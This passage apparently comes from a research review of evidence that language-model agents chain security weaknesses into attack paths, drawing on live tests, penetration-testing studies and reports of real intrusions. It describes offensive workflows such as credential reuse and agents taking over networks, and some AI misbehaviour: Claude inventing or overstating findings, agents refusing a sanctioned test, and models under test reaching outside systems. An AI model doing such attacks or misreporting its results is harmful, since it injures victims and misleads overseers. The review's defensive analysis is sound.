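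The other two methods had an advantage here, because a model that acts on a system can try a step and see whether anything blocks it. Both revealed a misconfiguration in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could exploit it in five independent steps to access other users' workloads and data, without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers found the path understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

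Two monitoring systems ran during the test. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag anything the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each host, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging copy. AISI does not report how soon these alerts came, or whether any of them concerned the five-step path. The alerts show that a good system could detect the agent's activity, but not that a defender would have stopped it in time.

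### How well the test fits the question

Among the published tests on real systems, this one comes closest to showing a model join weak signals into an attack path. Nobody had planted the path, and the platform's builders did not know about it. Using the test as evidence about networks in general still requires several assumptions.

AISI does not give severity ratings for the five steps, so it is unclear whether they were weak signals. It describes a single misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit, but it also reports that the most capable models chained together several flaws they had found. The path may have joined five small weaknesses, or it may have used one serious weakness that was hard to reach. Only the first case would resemble the fictional company with three servers, where each finding looks harmless alone.

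The path may have crossed several hosts. It ended in other users' workloads, and AISI calls this lateral movement, but the number of machines involved is not public.

AISI also did not compare the model's findings with those of a scanner set up to look for excessive cloud permissions, or with those of a graph tool that maps which accounts can take over others. The more advanced monitoring system did scan the cloud environment, and the misconfiguration had gone undiscovered, which is weak evidence that existing tools had missed it. The engineers' view that a routine review would have missed the path is informed, but they formed it after seeing the path.

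The agent started with a researcher's account, which made the test easier than an attack from the internet. The test is a fair model of an attack by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password, but it leaves out the stage of gaining a foothold. The setup error in Zero Energy also partly removed that stage.

This result comes from one platform, and the report does not give the number of failed attempts. The £150 is therefore the cost of one success, not the average cost of finding such a path. It is also unknown how many other paths the models missed.

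### Government code from nine organisations

The UK government ran a related test on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used models to look for vulnerabilities in code the government had already published. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre helped. The teams built their own tools around the models, so the exercise did not compare methods under equal conditions.

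One team passed each repository through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. AISI's source code review had often lacked this kind of check. Another department turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude.

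A third team's design is the most relevant to attack paths. The team first ran four conventional scanners and ranked their findings. A model then used the list as leads and searched the source code for more findings. Next, separate agents tried to combine individual findings into attack paths, and a last stage checked whether the results were viable. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre published only totals for all the teams, so readers cannot compare the scanners' list with the final one to see what the model added.

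Those totals were 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were already known and mitigated by other controls. The rest included critical weaknesses that could let an outsider bypass a login, obtain data or run commands. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The case study details one example, a government repository with an automated process that ran when somebody commented on a proposed code change. An outsider could write a comment that the process would execute as a command on its host machine. From there, the intruder might have obtained access tokens and used them to alter the repository. This attack path crosses two systems, but its first step was already critical, so a person sorting findings by severity would have started with that step.

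The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that the models traced vulnerabilities from one service to another, "which traditional scanners can't do". The claim is plausible and describes the ability in question, but the case study gives no example or count. The models also read code, which rarely contains the facts that link hosts in a real network. For example, the source code of the fictional company's database would not show that an old file on a web server contains a password for the only machine allowed to connect to the database.

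### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

The largest test on a running network took place at a university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and professional testers look for vulnerabilities in about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through the university's VPN. Each participant had a student account. The university already scanned its machines every month with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner.

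The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and starts other agents to follow up on anything interesting. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When a session ends, the system summarises its progress, clears the context and continues. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten hours.

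Each valid finding earned points for complexity and for severity. The complexity score depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), each rated from 1 to 10. A finding earned D + E points if the participant exploited the weakness, and D − 0.2E if they only confirmed it. Severity added 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. An unchanged factory password on a server's management system, for example, earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points.

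| Participant | Valid findings | Complexity | Severity | Total | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 | 11 |
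| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It led the next professional by 5.2 points, less than a single medium-severity finding would usually earn. The professionals also had much less time than the one to two weeks a normal penetration test allows.

The scaffold mattered here, as it had on MHBench. With all three running GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. ARTEMIS had shown no clear advantage over CyAgent on a set of single-host puzzles, which is further evidence that such puzzles are a poor guide to performance on a network. Incalmo, which did well on MHBench, stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task structure. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the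 task.

### Separate weaknesses or paths

The ranking provides little evidence about attack paths, because nearly all of ARTEMIS's valid findings were separate weaknesses, such as default passwords, outdated login software, and shared folders that anyone could read or change. On the paper's scale, a weakness that a tester can find only by chaining it with another gets a detection score of at least 6, and none of ARTEMIS's 15 valid findings scored above 4. The judges rated seven of the 15 as detectable with a vulnerability scanner, though the weaknesses had remained despite the university's monthly scans.

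ARTEMIS claimed access across systems in two findings. In one, it reported getting into a database through a shared folder, and in the other, it reported using the same credentials on several computers. The judges rejected both, and these were the only invalid submissions from the better version of ARTEMIS. The paper does not explain the rejections. But the judges accepted a professional's report of credentials that worked on several systems.

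A professional earned the highest detection score in the study, a 6, for finding a password in a publicly shared folder. This is almost the same weakness as the old configuration file in the fictional company. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 reported 14 shared folders that anyone could read, but neither version of ARTEMIS had a valid finding about a password in a shared folder. The password may have been in a different folder, so the agent didn't necessarily overlook it.

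The severity of a finding can depend on what the tester does next. Several participants reported a directory server that answered queries from anyone. The judges rated this low for the winning professional but critical for three participants, including ARTEMIS, whose reports also mentioned a credential. The reports may concern different servers. If they concern the same one, ARTEMIS made the finding more serious by reading what the server returned, which the winning professional did not do.

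Lin and colleagues observed that the best professionals were more likely to use a new weakness to go further, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. On a web page that gave remote control of Windows machines, ARTEMIS reported two minor configuration faults but missed the remote control, which eight of the ten professionals found. This was partly because ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Its reliance on the command line helped in another case, where both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old management system that the professionals' browsers would not load.

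The instructions and the scoring probably encouraged this behaviour. The agent's instructions were to find, exploit and record all the vulnerabilities it could, with no specified goal deeper in the network. A critical path through several weaknesses would earn about 24 points at a score of 8 for each part, while two default passwords on important machines would earn 28. An agent that behaved sensibly under these rules would collect separate weaknesses, so the test is weak evidence that ARTEMIS could not find paths.

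The researchers tested why ARTEMIS had missed some weaknesses. They chose four that the professionals had found and asked the GPT-5 version to look for each one at five levels of hints, with up to two hours per level. It found every weakness at one or more of these levels and succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials. The researchers concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Jiang and colleagues' results on RangeBench suggest the same.

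The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, or $944 for 16 hours, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The paper's headline figure of $18 an hour is for a version that came seventh. Two people also had to watch the agents, one from the research team and one from the university's IT department. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher for less money.

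### Small bugs joined within one program

Companies that tested Claude Mythos Preview on their own software provide stronger evidence that models combine low-severity weaknesses into chains. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model through Project Glasswing. Most of the chains the companies describe are within one program, not between hosts.

The links between hosts in an attack path depend on passwords, accounts and firewall rules, which are scattered over many machines and may not be recorded anywhere. An attack on a web browser can also take several steps, because the browser displays each page in a restricted process. An attacker may need one bug to run code in that process and another to escape into the rest of the browser. But both bugs are in the same program, and a model can read all the code that determines whether they can be used together.

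Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, had Mythos Preview examine more than 50 of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model combined low-severity bugs, which would normally have stayed unnoticed in a backlog, into a single more serious exploit, then wrote and ran code to prove that the exploit worked. Earlier models had found many of the same bugs and described why they mattered, but did not complete the chain. This is the clearest first-hand account of a model chaining bugs together, though Cloudflare does not say how many chains there were or describe one in full.

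When an agent in Cloudflare's system confirms a flaw in a shared library, the system starts another agent for each repository that uses the library. That agent traces whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. This is similar to attack graph analysis, except that the path runs through code rather than a network. Conventional software helps here too, by supplying an index of the code in all the repositories.

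The security company Palo Alto Networks had similar results. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), published in April, gives an example in which a model linked two medium-severity flaws and one low-severity flaw into one critical exploit. In May, after scanning more than 130 products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the company disclosed 75 problems under 26 CVE numbers, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. According to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the flaws might not have been worth disclosing alone but became high-severity in combination.

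These examples support the general idea that models can detect what a severity score leaves out. Palo Alto Networks also says the models are very good at judging misconfigurations and which attack paths are reachable, with the right scaffold. That claim is about networks, but the company gives no data for it and sells services that address the risk.

Finding many bugs does not show that a model can combine them into an attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 271 bugs in one version of the browser, 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, and Mozilla generally does not build full exploits to find out which bugs combine. Some of the model's attempts to escape the browser's restricted process failed because of a change Mozilla had made after earlier attacks of the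 same kind.

The number of findings also varies a lot between programs. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that Mythos found a single low-severity problem in its first scan. People often describe curl as one of the most thoroughly reviewed programs, so the low count may be due more to that earlier review than to the model's limits.

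The most dramatic claim about networks comes with almost no detail. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports a narrower claim from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the test as an exercise by intelligence agencies on their own systems. Neither Warner's account nor the official's makes clear whether the model combined weaknesses on different hosts.

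### False reports and the people who sort them

A model that reports hundreds of problems saves time only if most of them are real. The share that were real varied widely among the organisations that published figures.

| Who checked the reports | Source of the reports | Confirmed as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ten professional testers | 69 of 71 |
| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 |
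| Lin and colleagues | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | About 70% |
| Mostly outside security firms, for Anthropic | Mythos Preview on open-source software | 1,587 of 1,752 |
| curl's developers | Another AI scanner | 5 of 45 |

The rows use different standards. Lin and colleagues counted duplicates as invalid. curl's developers counted only security problems, and *curl on OSS-Scanner* adds that 36 of the other 40 reports described ordinary bugs. The figures for Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), cover only reports that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 reports, and more than a quarter of the reports described a real but less serious problem.

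Some false reports come from misreadings. ARTEMIS, for example, claimed to have logged in with a default password because the website returned a success code, but the site had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at a screen would have seen this at once. Other false reports come from how people use the models. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that it hedges most of them with words such as "potentially".

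False reports are a bigger problem for attack paths than for single findings. If 70% of a model's findings were real and the errors were independent, a path that depended on five of them would work only 17% of the time. At 90.6%, the share for Mythos Preview, it would work 61% of the time. A path that an agent has carried out needs much less checking, because a false finding would have stopped it. This is probably why AISI got more useful results from the two methods that acted on its platform.

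Companies that only read code can get some of the same benefit by having the model prove each bug. Mozilla's system creates and runs a test case for each suspected bug and dismisses those it cannot reproduce. Cloudflare also has a second agent try to disprove each finding, without letting it report new ones. Cloudflare found this more effective than telling one agent to be careful. Both companies put a lot of work into these systems, and Axios quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive as saying that company spent "a tremendous amount of time" on its own system.

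The price in tokens leaves out much of the cost. The government hackathons spent about £32 in tokens per finding. Twenty minutes of checking by an engineer at £100 an hour would cost slightly more. Repairs take longer still. By late May 2026, Anthropic had told developers of open-source software about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and they had fixed 75. Some developers had asked the company to slow down.

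Discarding low-rated findings would reduce the work, but at the fictional company it would also discard the finding about the old configuration file before a model could connect it to the file server. Cloudflare avoids some of this by tuning its system to report too much and filtering afterwards. For paths across hosts, it would be safer to look for combinations before dropping the low-rated findings, and then have people check only the paths that an agent has shown to work.

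## Reports of real intrusions that used language models

Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have published accounts of intruders using language models in the networks of companies and governments. Unlike the live tests, these intrusions happened without the organisations' agreement. The networks also had real defenders, which most simulated networks lack. But the accounts contain only what investigators recovered and chose to publish.

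### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

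| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Getting in | Mapped the target, found a weakness and attacked it (1 to 4 hours in one example) | Whether to go ahead with the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving between hosts | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and whether to enter the most sensitive systems |
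| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2 to 6 hours in one example) | What to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. These measure labour reasonably well but planning poorly, because a person who picks the target and approves each stage may shape the whole attack path with few requests.

Moving between hosts is the stage that matters most here. Anthropic reports that Claude tested credentials from one system on others and mapped which systems each one opened, without human direction. These links are the same kind as the old password that opens the fictional company's file server. But a program can find such links without understanding them, by trying every credential on every host. Forty credentials on 50 hosts would take 2,000 attempts, or about 17 minutes at two per second, and Anthropic observed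 rates of several operations per second. Anthropic doesn't describe a complete attack path for any victim, so it is unclear how often Claude inferred a link from what it had read.

It is also unclear how much information about the network any one instance of Claude had. The attackers' software divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to instances that lacked the wider context. Anthropic says in one place that this software tracked the attack and combined the results, and in another that Claude kept the context over several days. Both may be true, since Claude also helped to divide up the tasks. As with Incalmo, the scaffold may have contributed to the attack's success.

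Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, though Anthropic gives no error rate. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's report for this reason. Anthropic also named no victims, and it had detected the activity only by monitoring its own service. It did have direct access to the requests, and it had little to gain from admitting that spies had used its product. But its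 report also calls Claude's abilities crucial for defence, so describing Claude as very capable may have had some commercial benefit.

### A campaign against firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less skilled intruder, a Russian-speaking individual or small group. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the intruder broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages exposed to the internet. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to write software and plan attacks.

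The figure of 600 is the number of devices, not networks. AWS reports that the intruder then took over the directories of "multiple organizations". The intruder moved on from better-protected targets to easier ones, and their notes record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. AWS concludes that AI made this intruder more efficient and able to operate at a larger scale, but not more skilled.

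In one case, the intruder gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including services and working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. Researchers have rarely run this kind of desk test on a real network. AWS does not report whether the plan worked. It found that the models' instructions were generally accurate but that the intruder could not adapt them when conditions differed. If the plan failed, the reason might therefore be the intruder's limits more than the model's, and an agent acting on the results itself might have done better.

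At one organisation, the domain administrator's password may have come from the stolen firewall configuration. If so, a password in a file on one device gave control of the whole directory, much like the path in the fictional company. AWS could not rule out that the password was simply weak.

### Nine Mexican agencies and a water utility

Investigators have a better record of a campaign in which one operator compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Check Point Research, they recovered the material from servers the attacker controlled, and the security company Gambit Security analysed it. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists Gambit's figures, including 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands that AI carried out, and 305 internal servers that the operator analysed with an OpenAI model.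 According to a passage Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, so a second company with its own records took the claims seriously.

The figures work out at about five commands per prompt, so the operator was steering fairly often. But Gambit's chief strategy officer told VentureBeat that Claude also wrote thousands of reports telling the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use". A target paired with a credential is a link between hosts, so this is the most direct claim in any of these cases that a model connected findings. The claim would be stronger with a count of the plans that worked. The operator also kept asking Claude where to look next, and turned to ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement when Claude got stuck.

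The campaign also reached a water utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the intruder had Claude survey the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and industrial systems. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Dragos found that Claude recognised the server's potential importance on its own and looked for a way through to the water infrastructure. The attack never breached the industrial network, as Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports.

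This is good evidence that the model noticed the server's importance, which came from what the server connected to. A severity score for a flaw on that server might well leave those connections out. However, the server was probably easier to recognise than a forgotten password, since it ran software made for managing industrial equipment.

### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* gives the fullest description of a path through several systems. It describes a ransomware attack on a company that Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated. The intruder got in through a public service and used agents to map the company's internal services. The agents searched the company's code and found passwords and access tokens. Some of these gave access to the system that stored the company's other secrets, including administrator credentials.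 The intruder later obtained cloud keys from the software build system and used them to run the company's own AI services.

The attack did not require a previously unknown flaw. A token in a code repository is of little use to an intruder until they find the system it opens, so this attack resembles the three-host example more closely than the other cases do. The company's controls on code changes blocked an attempt to plant backdoors, but the intruder already had the cloud keys and carried on.

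The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks. The evidence for what the models did is weaker. Some of it comes from the attacker, who described the AI tools during negotiations and had an interest in seeming formidable. Unit 42 also found signs of AI use, such as files for passing information between agents. These signs confirm that agents took part, but they do not show who chose the route. Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous but also says the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions.

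### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intrusions that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone political hacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

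One of the criminals used an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for embedded secrets with a conventional program rather than a language model. This system and a similar one supplied the first credentials for most of that person's confirmed breaches. So a password in a forgotten file can escape an ordinary vulnerability scanner and still be easy for other software to find.

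Anthropic says that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. None of the intrusions used Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what Google believes was the first intrusion that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that studies software updates, works out which flaw each one fixes and attacks machines that still have it. The system mainly automates breaking in, so it is weak evidence about paths across many hosts. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, reports several other incidents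 in 2026 in which models under test reached real outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Which intrusions become public

Investigators can only report the intrusions they detect, and careless intruders are easier to detect. AWS learned so much because the intruder had left plans and victims' data on a publicly readable server. If one in five intruders who use AI were careless, and investigators were ten times as likely to catch a careless intruder as a careful one, careless intruders would make up 71% of the known cases. Public reports may therefore understate what a skilled operator could do with the same models.

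AI developers also can't see all misuse of AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Even in Anthropic's data, only 6.5% of the 832 accounts (about 54) used AI to help with lateral movement, compared with 67.3% that used it to write malware.

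Companies then choose which cases to publish, which probably makes the models look more capable than they are. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Unit 42 handled more than 750 major incidents in 2025, according to its *Incident Response Report* (2026), so one striking case is almost no evidence of how common such attacks are. Companies would rarely publish a report about an agent that searched a network for a day and found nothing. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42's account of the ransomware case ends by recommending the company's own AI defence service.

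These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The cases can show that something has happened at least once, but we can't estimate a success rate from them.

### Whose plan it was

None of the reports has a comparison group of similar intruders attacking similar networks without models, so investigators can't measure what the models added. Instead, they estimate how long the attack would have taken people without a model. Unit 42's estimate was two weeks. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that the security company Sygnia estimated weeks for an attack that a lone intruder completed in 72 hours. Experienced investigators can make a sensible guess, but even if a model made an attack faster, the intruder might have found the same path without it.

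The investigators also worked from different material, which affects how well they could separate the model's planning from the operator's.

| Case | What investigators had | What would still be hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Requests to Claude | What people planned elsewhere |
| Firewall campaign | Plans, software and notes on the intruder's server | Whether the models' plans worked |
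| Mexican agencies | Recovered prompts and a record of commands | What the operator already knew |
| Ransomware attack | Traces of the intrusion and the attacker's statements | What the attacker told the agents to do |

An operator can also put a plan into an agent's instructions before the attack begins. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a framework that took thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with its own technical problems. It ran without an operator for much of that time, but it followed playbooks that somebody had prepared.

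Vague instructions are better evidence that the model did the planning. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies with such prompts. If the prompts were that vague, the agents must have worked out most of the details themselves, but each breach could still have been a simple attack on a single host.

Researchers could use the Mexican record to measure the model's part in finding the path. For each move to a new server, they could check whether the operator or the model first mentioned that server and the credential that opened it. The results would cover only one campaign, but they would be a far better measure than the model's share of the commands.
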